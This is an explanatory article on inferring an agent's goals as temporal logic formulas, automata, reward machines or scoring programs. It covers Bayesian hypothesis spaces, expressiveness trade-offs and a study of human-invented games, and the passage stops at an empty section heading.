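# Inferring Goals Written as Temporal Logic Formulas or Programs

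## Inferring a goal from a language of possible goals

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to do by watching what it does. The agent and the observer can each be a person or a robot. Many computational methods for goal inference are Bayesian. The observer assigns a probability to each goal in a set of possible goals, then revises the probabilities as the agent acts. Researchers often write out this set by hand, but they can instead generate it from a formal language, using a few rules for building expressions. Each goal is then a formula of temporal logic (a logic for statements about what happens over time), an automaton or a short program.

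### What a fixed list leaves out

An errand robot in an office building takes three steps, and at each step it is in the mail room (a), at the printer (b) or in the office (c). It can stay where it is or return to an earlier location, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible routes. An observer watches it go to the mail room, then the printer, then the office, and wants to know what the errand was.

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. For a goal g and observed behaviour D,

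P(g | D) = P(g) · P(D | g) / Σ P(g′) · P(D | g′),

where the sum runs over every goal g′ that the observer considers. That set of goals is the hypothesis space. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the robot moves. P(D | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with goal g would behave in the way observed. P(g | D) is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the behaviour.

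Now suppose the observer's list has only two goals, "visit the office" and "stay in the mail room throughout", but the real errand is to collect some letters, copy them at the printer and then deliver them. The real errand is not on the list, so its prior is zero. Because the numerator of the posterior is multiplied by the prior, the posterior is also zero, however many more mornings the observer watches the agent go from the mail room to the printer to the office. The posteriors of the listed goals still have to add up to one. If an agent meant to stay in the mail room would never leave it, the first morning rules out that goal, and "visit the office" has a posterior of one. The observer is now certain that visiting the office was the whole errand, and nothing in the calculation shows that a better explanation is missing.

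A longer list of possible goals only partly fixes this problem. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) note in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that computational models of human goal inference have mostly assumed a small, fixed set of goals. Their experiment used Block Words, a game in which people guess the word that someone is spelling with a stack of lettered blocks. Earlier versions of the game gave people 5 to 20 candidate words. In this version, participants knew only that the word was English and had three to eight letters. With 9 to 11 blocks, that left roughly 150 to 800 possible words. An exact Bayesian observer has to simulate the spelling of each one, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of words. Even then, any word missing from the dictionary still has a probability of zero.

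### Propositions and traces

The basic statements in a language of goals are called atomic propositions. An atomic proposition, such as "the robot is at the printer", is true or false at each moment, and the language does not break it down further. A labelling function takes the state of the world and returns the atomic propositions that hold in it. Several can hold at once. For example, in the floor plan used in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026), a robot can be in the lab, at its charger and within wifi range at the same time. The errand robot is simpler because exactly one of a, b and c is true at each step.

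A trace records which atomic propositions hold at each step of a behaviour, so the robot's morning is the trace a, b, c. A demonstration is a trace produced by someone pursuing the goal to be inferred. Tumova and colleagues start a new step whenever the set of true propositions changes, but mention that others record the propositions at regular intervals. A ten-minute wait at the printer adds one step under their convention, but may add hundreds if steps are recorded at regular intervals. The errand robot's steps occur at regular intervals, so a, a, a is one of its 27 traces.

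### Four operators

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→). The errand robot's traces end after three steps, so the relevant definitions are the ones that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give for LTLf, the version of the logic for traces that end. They define truth at a step, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

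- F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds now or at some later step. The trace a, b, c satisfies F c, and a, b, a violates it.
- G φ, "always φ", is true if φ holds now and at every later step. The trace a, c, a satisfies G ¬b (never go to the printer), and a, b, c violates it.
- X φ, "next φ", is true if there is a next step and φ holds at it. The trace a, b, c satisfies X b, and b, a, c violates it.
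- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one. The trace a, b, c satisfies ¬c U b (stay out of the office until you have been to the printer), and a, c, b violates it.

Some of these differ from everyday usage. "Eventually" includes the present, so a robot that starts in the office has already satisfied F c. "Until" requires the second thing to happen, so the trace a, a, a violates ¬c U b even though the robot never enters the office. X is false at the last step, whatever formula it applies to, because there is no next step, so X X X c is false of all 27 traces. For the same reason, ¬X c and X ¬c are not equivalent, since at the last step ¬X c is true and X ¬c is false.

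### A grammar for goals

A grammar is a finite set of rules that builds every allowed formula from smaller parts. With the errand robot's three propositions put in, De Giacomo and Vardi's grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= a | b | c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The vertical bars separate alternatives. A formula is one of the three propositions, or "not" in front of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and", and so on. The grammar has no separate rules for F and G because F φ abbreviates true U φ and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. "Or" and "implies" are also abbreviations.

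Four of the seven alternatives contain φ, so formulas can be nested inside one another and there is no longest formula. For example, adding X to the front of F c gives X F c, then X X F c, and so on.

Three examples show how to build formulas. Putting F in front of the proposition c gives F c, "visit the office". F a is built the same way, and joining it to F c with "and" gives F a ∧ F c, "visit the mail room and the office", in either order. The third formula is easiest to build from the inside out. Joining b to F c gives b ∧ F c, which means being at the printer now and at the office now or later. Putting F in front lets the printer visit come at any time. Joining that to a and putting F in front once more gives F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), "visit the mail room, then the printer, then the office". This is the errand that was missing from the observer's list, and it can be built without anyone having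 thought of it beforehand.

The same rules also produce quite different goals. For example, G(a → F c) requires that whenever the robot visits the mail room, it visits the office at that step or later. The trace b, b, b satisfies this goal because the robot never visits the mail room, so it has no mail to deliver.

### Specifications as sets of traces

Every formula divides the traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a goal, which it calls a specification, as the set of traces of some fixed length that count as success. These traces record states and actions, which is more detail than the errand robot needs. Logical operations become operations on sets. "And" keeps the traces that are in both specifications, "or" keeps those that are in at least one, and "not"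 keeps those outside a specification. Because a trace can only succeed or fail, the paper acknowledges that "run as fast as possible" is not a specification, but adds that "win the race" can often be used instead.

Many formulas must share a specification, because the grammar has infinitely many formulas while 27 traces have only 2²⁷ subsets, about 134 million. For example, over three steps, a, b, c is the only trace that satisfies F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) and the only one that satisfies a ∧ X(b ∧ X c). If the robot has a fourth step, the two formulas no longer share a specification, because a, a, b, c satisfies the first and violates the second. An observer who has seen only three-step mornings has no evidence about which formula is right, but the choice between them determines what the observer will expect, or do, when there is more time.

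### Four goals that fit

Four candidates are enough to show the difficulty.

| Goal | Formula | In words | Traces that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | F c | visit the office | 19 |
| g2 | F a ∧ F c | visit the mail room and the office | 12 |
| g3 | F a ∧ F b ∧ F c | visit all three places | 6 |
| g4 | F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)) | visit all three, in that order | 1 |

Of the 27 traces, eight (2 × 2 × 2) never reach the office, which leaves 19 that satisfy g1. For g2, we subtract the eight that miss the office and the eight that miss the mail room. This subtracts b, b, b twice, because it misses both, so we add one back and get 27 − 8 − 8 + 1 = 12. Three places can be visited in three steps in six orders, and only one of those orders satisfies g4.

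The observer sees a, b, c, and all four goals fit.

More demonstrations of the same errand will not rule out any of the four goals. Their sets of traces are nested: any trace that satisfies g4 also satisfies g3, any that satisfies g3 also satisfies g2, and any that satisfies g2 also satisfies g1. If the robot's goal is g4 and it succeeds every morning, every trace will be a, b, c, which satisfies all four goals. If its goal were g1, it might one day produce b, b, c. Assuming the robot always achieves its goal, that single trace would rule out g2, g3 and g4. Demonstrations can therefore rule out a goal that is too strict, but not one that is too loose. A second robot that learned g1 from watching the first could go straight to the office and stay there without delivering anything.

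Exactly half of all the possible specifications, about 67 million, contain the trace a, b, c, so many remain besides these four. One of them is the set of all 27 traces, which can be written as the formula G true. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give this formula as their example of a useless answer, because the demonstrator's behaviour satisfies it but random behaviour does too.

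Fit alone therefore does little to identify the goal, and any preference for one goal over another must enter Bayes' rule through the likelihood or the prior. The likelihood can favour a goal that few traces achieve, because an agent with a looser goal would probably have done something else. The prior can favour some formulas, usually shorter ones, before the robot has moved. For the errand robot these two preferences conflict, since g4 is the strictest of the four candidates and g1 is the shortest.

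### Where the approach came from

The logic came from software verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed it as a way to prove that programs behave correctly over time, including those, such as operating systems, that are not supposed to halt. He used only F and G, and he counted the present as part of the future, as LTL still does. He listed robot-driving programs among the systems his definition covered, but his examples were all about ordinary software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* traces the other two operators further back, "next" to a mention by the philosopher Arthur Prior in 1967 and "until" to Hans Kamp's 1968 doctoral dissertation.

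Research on inferring goals from behaviour has two separate histories, one in machine learning and one in psychology. In machine learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem of finding the reward function that observed behaviour maximises, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. It first characterised all the reward functions under which a given way of acting is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which is as useless an answer as G true. In psychology, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) modelled how people interpret the actions of others. The modelled observer assumes that agents act more or less rationally to reach their goals, and uses Bayes' rule to infer those goals from their actions. By 2009, in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum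 were calling this Bayesian inverse planning.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that depends only on the current state, which cannot capture the errand robot's goal. Suppose each location has a fixed reward and the robot maximises the total over three steps. The robot can be anywhere at any step, so it does best by staying at a location with the highest reward. The trace a, b, c can be optimal only if all three locations have the same reward, and then all 27 traces are equally good. The same is true if later rewards are discounted. One can add past locations to the state, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the number of states then generally grows exponentially with the length of the history.

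They also found that learned rewards can be brittle. In a grid world where an agent had to reach a charging tile without touching lava, they used a standard method to learn a reward from demonstrations, and an agent maximising it behaved well. They then removed one charging tile. Under the same reward and discount factor, the agent's best route now ran through lava, although a safe route to another charger was available. The goal "reach a charger and never touch lava" would have meant the same thing on both maps.

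The specification inference papers of 2017 and 2018 combined these lines of work. Kasenberg and Scheutz kept the set-up of inverse reinforcement learning but replaced the reward function with an LTL formula. Their non-Bayesian method searches for formulas that score well both on simplicity and on how well they explain the behaviour (and distinguish it from random action). Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recast the task as finding the single most probable specification given the demonstrations.

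Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), went furthest towards the full Bayesian treatment, with an explicit prior over formulas and a posterior that spreads probability across many of them. They tested it on a synthetic navigation task and on setting a dinner table, and reported that the inferred specifications were over 90% similar to the true ones. To keep the problem manageable, they limited the hypothesis space to LTL formulas that join three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be complete, and constraints on the order of the subtasks. They also assumed that the observer already has all the propositions the task requires. Any goal that does not fit this template, or that depends on something for which the observer has no proposition, still has a prior of zero.

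## Choosing a logic or an automaton to state goals in

A template for formulas rules out goals, just as a short list of candidate goals does, so the choice of language determines which goals can have a probability above zero. A richer language can express more goals, but it also allows more wrong explanations of the same demonstrations, and some goals are much harder to plan for or learn to achieve.

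### Form and meaning

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. A goal's form is the expression that represents it, and they define its meaning as a preference between ways of behaving. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second may be easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

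A specification's form is its formula, and its meaning is the set of traces that satisfy the formula. F b and ¬G ¬b both mean "visit the printer", although their syntax trees have two and four nodes respectively. Similarly, multiplying every reward by ten changes the form of the goal but not which behaviour is best.

The expressive power of a language is the range of meanings it can express, however long the formulas have to be. Length still matters to a Bayesian observer whose prior favours short formulas. The same goal may need a longer formula in one language than in another, so two languages with the same expressive power can lead the observer to infer different goals from the same behaviour.

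### From the final state to finite memory

The table below lists the languages from least to most expressive, but only roughly, because some of them describe different kinds of trace. Each step the errand robot spends at the printer counts as one visit.

| Language | A goal it can state | A goal it cannot state |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the final state | finish in the office | visit the printer, then finish in the office |
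| LTL over endless traces | keep returning to the printer forever | be at the printer on every second step, and anywhere in between |
| LTLf | visit the mail room, then the printer, then the office | visit the printer an even number of times |
| LTLf with past-time operators | finish in the office, having been to the printer since last leaving the mail room | visit the printer a number of times divisible by three |
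| Signal temporal logic | reach the office within ten minutes and stay half a metre from people | visit the printer an odd number of times |
| Deterministic finite automaton (DFA) | visit the printer an even number of times | visit the mail room exactly as often as the printer |
| Reward machine | earn 10 points for a delivery and lose 1 for each detour | rank ways of acting by their chance of never entering the mail room, on an endless run |

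**Final states.** A condition on the final state does not depend on how the robot got there. The errand robot can finish in three places, so only 2³ = 8 of the roughly 134 million possible specifications are goals of this kind.

**Endless traces.** LTL in its original form describes behaviour that never stops, such as a patrol. G F b means that from every step there is a later visit to the printer, and F G b means that the robot eventually stays there for good. On a trace that ends, both formulas mean only that the robot is at the printer on the last step. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) gives another pair of goals that differ only on endless traces, "p happens" and "p happens for a last time", since on a trace that ends, anything that happens must have a last time. Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that even over endless traces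 LTL cannot express some properties that are easy to write as regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition), such as being at the printer on every second step.

LTLf is usually the more natural choice for errands, because they end, but it cannot count in cycles. *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives an exact test for which goals temporal logic can express on finite traces. One requirement is that each goal has some number n such that repeating any stretch of behaviour n + 1 times instead of n times never changes whether the goal is met. "Visit the printer an even number of times" fails this requirement, because one more visit always changes whether the goal is met.

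This limit applies only when traces can be arbitrarily long. If every trace has three steps, a formula can list the successful ones, so LTLf can express every specification the errand robot could have. Fourteen of the 27 possible traces have an even number of printer visits. Writing each as a formula like a ∧ X(b ∧ X c) and joining them with "or" takes 111 nodes. With ten steps, there would be 29,525 traces to list. For short demonstrations, a language may be able to express every goal but require such long formulas for some that a prior favouring short formulas gives them almost no probability.

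**Past-time operators** refer to the current step and earlier ones, and a formula built from them is evaluated at the last step of the trace. H φ ("historically") is true if φ has held at every step so far, and P φ ("once") is true if φ has held at some step so far. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ has held at some step so far and φ has held at every step after the most recent step where ψ held. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) reports that a purely past-time version of LTLf has the same expressive power as LTLf. Converting its formulas into automata takes exponentially less computation in the worst case. But translating between the two logics takes a lot of computation, so goals have to be written in past-time form from the start to get this benefit.

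**Signal temporal logic.** Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces atomic propositions with numerical thresholds, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 0.5 metres", and attaches time limits to its operators. It also gives a score called robustness, which Tumova and colleagues describe for an "always" formula as the smallest margin over time. With the 0.5-metre threshold, the robustness is 0.1 if the robot's closest approach to anyone is 0.6 metres, and −0.2 if it is 0.3 metres.

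An observer must also infer STL's thresholds, and demonstrations may not settle them. If the closest approach in the demonstrations is 0.6 metres, every minimum-distance threshold up to 0.6 metres fits. Thresholds also don't help with counting in cycles. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) treats STL as equivalent to LTL when time passes in discrete steps. Planning is also harder with STL. Tumova and colleagues note that synthesis problems are generally decidable for LTL but generally undecidable for STL.

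**Automata.** A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of memory states, including a start state. A transition rule determines the next memory state from the current one and the propositions that are true. The DFA accepts a trace if it ends in a memory state marked as accepting. The even-visits goal needs only two memory states, "even" and "odd". The DFA starts in "even", switches at every printer visit and accepts if it ends in "even". This DFA has no equivalent LTLf formula, although every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA. *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) uses that conversion from formulas to DFAs to recognise goals.

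A DFA cannot check that the robot visited the mail room exactly as often as the printer. Suppose it has ten states. Two of the counts from 0 to 10 mail room visits must leave it in the same state. If the robot then visits the printer as many times as one of those counts, the DFA gives the same answer for both, so one answer is wrong. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) shows that a logic with counting operators can state this goal in one short equation, #a − #b = 0, where #a counts mail room visits and #b counts printer visits.

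An observer who wants the expressive power of a DFA can still state goals as formulas by using linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf). De Giacomo and Vardi proposed this logic, which combines temporal logic with regular expressions. Checking whether a formula can be satisfied has the same worst-case complexity in LDLf as in LTLf. Smith and Vardi (2025) obtain the same bound in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* for a variant whose formulas contain automata.

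**Reward machines.** A reward machine has finite memory, like a DFA, but outputs a number at every step. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved that, for tasks with a maximum length, a reward machine can reproduce any reward that depends on the history of propositions and takes finitely many values. Their proof uses a separate memory state for each step of each possible trajectory, so the resulting machine could be enormous.

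On endless runs, reward machines and LTL each have an advantage. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies they can produce, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose a policy sends the robot into the mail room with probability ε at each step, and the goal is G ¬a, "never enter the mail room". The robot is certain to succeed if ε is zero, but with any larger ε it will eventually enter the mail room, so its probability of success is zero. LTL therefore ranks ε = 0 above every other value and ranks the others as equally bad. The discounted total from a reward machine changes gradually with the policy, so it cannot produce this ranking.

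### Recharging without touching lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue for logical goals using a grid of coloured tiles. The agent has to reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava tiles. If it steps in water on a blue tile, it has to dry off on a brown tile before recharging. Its location alone does not show whether it is doing well, because entering a yellow tile is wrong only if it is wet. The task needs two bits of memory, one for whether the agent is wet and one for whether it has ever recharged while wet.

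With past-time operators, the goal is

(H ¬red ∧ P yellow) ∧ H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

The first bracket means that the agent has never touched lava and has reached a charger. The rest means that whenever the agent was on a charger after being in water, it had stepped on a drying tile and had not been back in the water since.

The failure described earlier, in which a learned reward led the agent through lava after one charger was removed, occurred in a simpler version without water or drying tiles. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned the reward by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that allows for imperfect demonstrators. The reward depended on whether the agent was on lava, on a charger or wet. The discount factor was 0.69, so a reward eight steps away counted for about 5% of its value.

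This can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that recharging gives a reward of 10 and touching lava gives a reward of −2. On the original map, a safe charger is three steps away and is worth 10 × 0.69³ ≈ 3.3. If that charger is removed, the agent can reach another safely in eight steps, which is worth about 0.5. It can also take a four-step route that crosses lava on the second step, which is worth about 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, so it chooses the route through lava.

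A lava penalty of 4 would have prevented this. But on the original map the nearest safe charger is best under either penalty, so a demonstrator who always takes the best route gives no evidence about which penalty is right. The failure therefore shows that demonstrations on one map can leave the size of a reward too uncertain to rely on elsewhere, not that state-based rewards can't express "avoid lava". The drying rule is a stronger argument for logic, because no reward based on location alone can express it.

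The same uncertainty about size makes rewards hard to combine. Multiplying a recharging reward by 100 leaves the best way to recharge unchanged, but once that reward is added to a lava penalty, the multiplication can decide whether the agent crosses lava. Separate demonstrations of the two tasks do not reveal the right ratio. Specifications avoid this problem because joining two of them with "and" always keeps the traces that are in both. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the combined score is the smaller of the two, so an agent gains nothing by achieving one goal at the expense of the other.

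Combining behaviours can fail too. Abel and Ho describe a rat with two routes to a large cheese, one passing a small blue cheese and the other a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three.

A combination of goals can be well defined but impossible to achieve. If lava surrounds every charger, no trace satisfies "recharge and avoid lava". Every trace then scores zero, and waiting safely scores the same as walking into the lava.

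### When a state-based reward is enough

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

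One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A smaller example shows why a reward fails here. An agent moves between two states and has two actions in each. The task is to use a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states, so the reward also makes it optimal to use the same action in both. Temporal logic can state this task if the traces record actions, because a formula can compare what the agent did in one state with what it did in the other.

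Such cases also occur among randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists, and proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

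Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They started from preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and showed that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of decision theory:

- Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good.
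- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

They call the fifth condition temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same experience t comes before two different histories. The difference in value between the histories may shrink by a factor γ(t), but that factor can depend only on t. When all five conditions hold, the value of experience t followed by history h is

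u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can vary from one experience to another.

The drying rule, which forbids recharging while wet, breaks the fifth condition. Under this rule alone, recharging and standing still are equally acceptable for a dry agent, so the difference in value is zero. If the agent steps into water before each of them, recharging breaks the rule and standing still does not, so their values differ. Multiplying the original difference of zero by a factor γ cannot produce this nonzero difference.

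The remedy is to make wetness part of what the agent observes. The agent can then distinguish recharging while wet from recharging while dry, and a reward can penalise one of them. The same remedy works for any DFA or reward machine. Xu and colleagues show for their machines that adding the machine's memory to the environment's state makes the reward Markov again. Markov rewards are therefore enough for many history-dependent goals once the state contains the right memory. When the goal is unknown, the memory it needs is also unknown, and inferring a formula or an automaton is one way to find it.

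### Trade-offs

Yes-or-no goals have a different weakness, which is that they don't distinguish degrees of success or failure. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A specification could require it to arrive within 30 minutes and use no more than a set amount of energy. But arriving after 29 minutes would then count the same as arriving after 12, and arriving after 31 minutes the same as never arriving.

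Subramani and colleagues show that LTL cannot rank three policies as best, middle and worst if neither the environment nor the policies involve chance. Each policy then produces one trajectory, and a formula is either true or false of it. A ranking is possible when chance is involved, because the policies can satisfy the formula with different probabilities, such as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. For example, "win the race" can stand in for "run as fast as possible" if the runner might lose at any moment, because running faster then makes winning more likely.

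Reward machines and STL robustness both allow degrees of success, but a single numerical scale also has limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that treating reward as a full account of goals excludes values that cannot be compared with one another, as well as some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues show that even a common engineering goal, maximising one average reward while keeping another above a limit, can violate the independence and continuity axioms. An observer needs to judge whether the demonstrator was trying to meet a requirement or balance several things, because a space of yes-or-no goals does not contain the right answer in the second case.

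### Goals without a deadline

Endless traces bring a further difficulty when an agent knows its goal but has to learn how its environment works. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such an agent can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a finite amount of experience only if some fixed number of opening steps always settles whether the formula holds. "The robot is at the printer for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the printer" and "never enter the mail room" do not.

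Their example has two actions and an agent whose goal is to eventually reach a state h. At each step, one action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that keeps choosing the first action is certain to reach h eventually, however small p is, while one that keeps choosing the second never will. But the agent cannot tell the actions apart until something happens. If p is 0.00001, the chance of seeing anything in 1,000 attempts is about 1%. For any fixed number of attempts, p could be so small that the agent would probably learn nothing from them.

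Discounted rewards avoid this problem by giving distant success almost no value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching h, even the right action is worth only about 0.001, so choosing the wrong one loses at most that much. A deadline also helps, because "reach h within 20 steps" is settled after 20 steps. Other methods replace the formula with an approximation that has adjustable parameters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) notes that these approximations match the original goal only in a limit that the parameters never reach.

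The theorem is about learning to achieve a known goal, but inferring an unknown goal from endless behaviour raises a related problem. A week of hourly returns to the printer neither confirms nor violates G F b, because the robot might continue forever or stop tomorrow. LTLf avoids this problem when demonstrations are complete errands, because every LTLf formula is either true or false of a finished trace.

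### Choosing the propositions

A richer logic cannot make up for a missing proposition. Suppose the observer of the coloured grid has propositions for lava, water and chargers, but none for drying tiles. One agent steps in water, crosses a drying tile and recharges. Another does the same but crosses an ordinary tile instead of a drying tile. The observer records the same trace for both: blue, then nothing, then yellow. Any formula, DFA or reward machine evaluated on this trace gives the same result for both agents, so the drying rule is outside the hypothesis space.

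Propositions can describe things other than location. Tumova and colleagues mention "there is a cup on the table" and "the robot is at a safe distance from a human". Each additional proposition makes the space of goals larger. If the errand robot's observer also records whether the robot is carrying letters, each step has six possible descriptions instead of three. The number of possible three-step traces then rises from 27 to 6³ = 216, and the number of specifications rises from 2²⁷ to 2²¹⁶.

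Leaving that proposition out also causes a problem. The errand was about letters, but even the strictest of the four candidate formulas, F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F c)), refers only to the rooms. A robot that infers this formula and acts on it could visit the mail room, the printer and the office in the right order without carrying any letters.

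## Stating goals as programs

A formula is either true or false of a trace, and each of its propositions describes one fixed fact, such as the robot being at the printer. Some goals are hard to express this way, such as beating a personal best or putting away every toy in a room, however many there are. A reward-producing program takes a trace and returns a score, and it can count, do arithmetic and refer to any object of a given kind.

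### One goal written both ways

Suppose a player wants to throw as many balls as possible into a bin from behind a line. In LTLf, each ball needs its own propositions. For ball 1, let hold₁ mean that the player is holding it, fly₁ that it is moving and nobody is holding it, and in₁ that it is at rest in the bin. Let "behind" mean that the player is behind the line. A good throw of ball 1 is then

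T₁ = F(behind ∧ hold₁ ∧ X(fly₁ ∧ (fly₁ U in₁))).

At some step the player is behind the line with the ball. At the next step the ball is moving freely, and it keeps moving until it comes to rest in the bin.

With three balls, "at least one good throw" is T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ T₃, and "good throws with at least two balls" is (T₁ ∧ T₂) ∨ (T₁ ∧ T₃) ∨ (T₂ ∧ T₃). No formula can express "as many as possible", because that goal ranks three balls above two and two above one.

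Even the thresholds become long formulas. "At least five of ten balls", written in the same way, needs an alternative for each of the 252 ways to choose five balls, for a total of 15,119 nodes. Shorter versions exist, but they all have to mention every ball, and someone has to rewrite the formula if an eleventh ball is added.

As a program, in informal notation, the goal takes four lines:

```
good throw of ball b into bin n:
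    first  the player holds b and is behind the line
    then   b is moving and nobody holds it, for one or more steps
    then   b is at rest in n

score = number of different balls that have had a good throw
```

The variable b stands for any ball in the room, so the program works unchanged for any number of balls. Replacing the last line with "number of good throws" would let the player score repeatedly with one ball. Subtracting a point for each miss would reward accuracy.

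A reward machine could produce the same scores for a fixed set of balls, but it would have to keep track of which ones had already scored. Ten balls give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and tracking a ball through the air would require more states. The program's main advantage here is therefore that it is shorter, which matters if the observer's prior favours short expressions. When counts have no upper limit, programs can also express goals that no DFA can. For example, a program can check that the errand robot visited the mail room exactly as often as the printer by keeping two counters and comparing them at the end.

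### Games that people invented

In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected goals from people to see whether programs could represent them. Online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and furniture, then invented a single-player game with a scoring system. One game gave a point each time the player bounced a ball off a wall and caught or touched it again. Another gave 10 points for each stack of five particular blocks in a set order.

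The final dataset had 98 games. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) left out games that were unclear, duplicated or against the rules, and two that were too complex to model. The dataset therefore leans towards games that are easy to translate into programs. Because every game had to have a score, the dataset also can't show how often people's everyday goals involve scoring.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a language they adapted from PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. Every program has a gameplay section, which describes the events that matter, and a scoring section, which turns counts of those events into points. A program can also include instructions for setting up the room and conditions for ending the game. An interpreter converts the program into a state machine, runs it over a recording of someone playing and returns the score. The researchers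 revised the grammar as they translated, which partly explains why it covers these games well.

Writing the games as programs made their structure easy to count. Ignoring which objects were involved, the researchers found 126 different building blocks, each a small condition with its timing, such as "at some point the player holds an object". The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and half of the 126 appeared only once. People also showed physical common sense, since they threw balls, stacked blocks and occasionally threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

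### Learning which programs look human

Most programs that the grammar allows would make strange games. Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a fitness function to measure how much a program resembles a human game. The function computes a weighted sum of 89 features of the program, using learned weights. Some features concern form, such as the size of the syntax tree or the presence of redundant conditions. Two concern feasibility and are based on whether anyone in 382 recordings of participants in the room had ever made the program's conditions true.

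The function also needed bad examples. For each human game, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies, 100,352 in total, by deleting a random part of the syntax tree and growing a random replacement from the grammar. A game about throwing a ball into a bin might become one about throwing a ball until the desk is inside it. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

loss = −log [ exp f(g) / (exp f(g) + Σ exp f(g′)) ],

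where f is the fitness, g is a human game and the sum runs over corrupted games g′. With a single corrupted game of equal fitness, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the human game's fitness is higher by 3, the loss falls to 0.05, so there is little left to gain from pushing the two further apart.

The researchers searched for new games with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game. A game's cell depends on how many of its gameplay elements match each of nine common types, how many elements it has in total, and whether it needs setup. The search starts from random programs, not human games. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a game from the archive and changes it at random, for example by swapping part of its syntax tree with part of another game's. The new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or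 if it is fitter than the game already there.

Of the 2,000 games it produced, 1,889 had a higher fitness than the least fit human game, and 1,000 had a higher fitness than the median one. The researchers also drew as many programs directly from the grammar as the full search had generated, with rule frequencies fitted to the human games, but this did much worse. Using common rules is evidently not enough to make a coherent game, because the parts also have to fit together.

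### What the raters found

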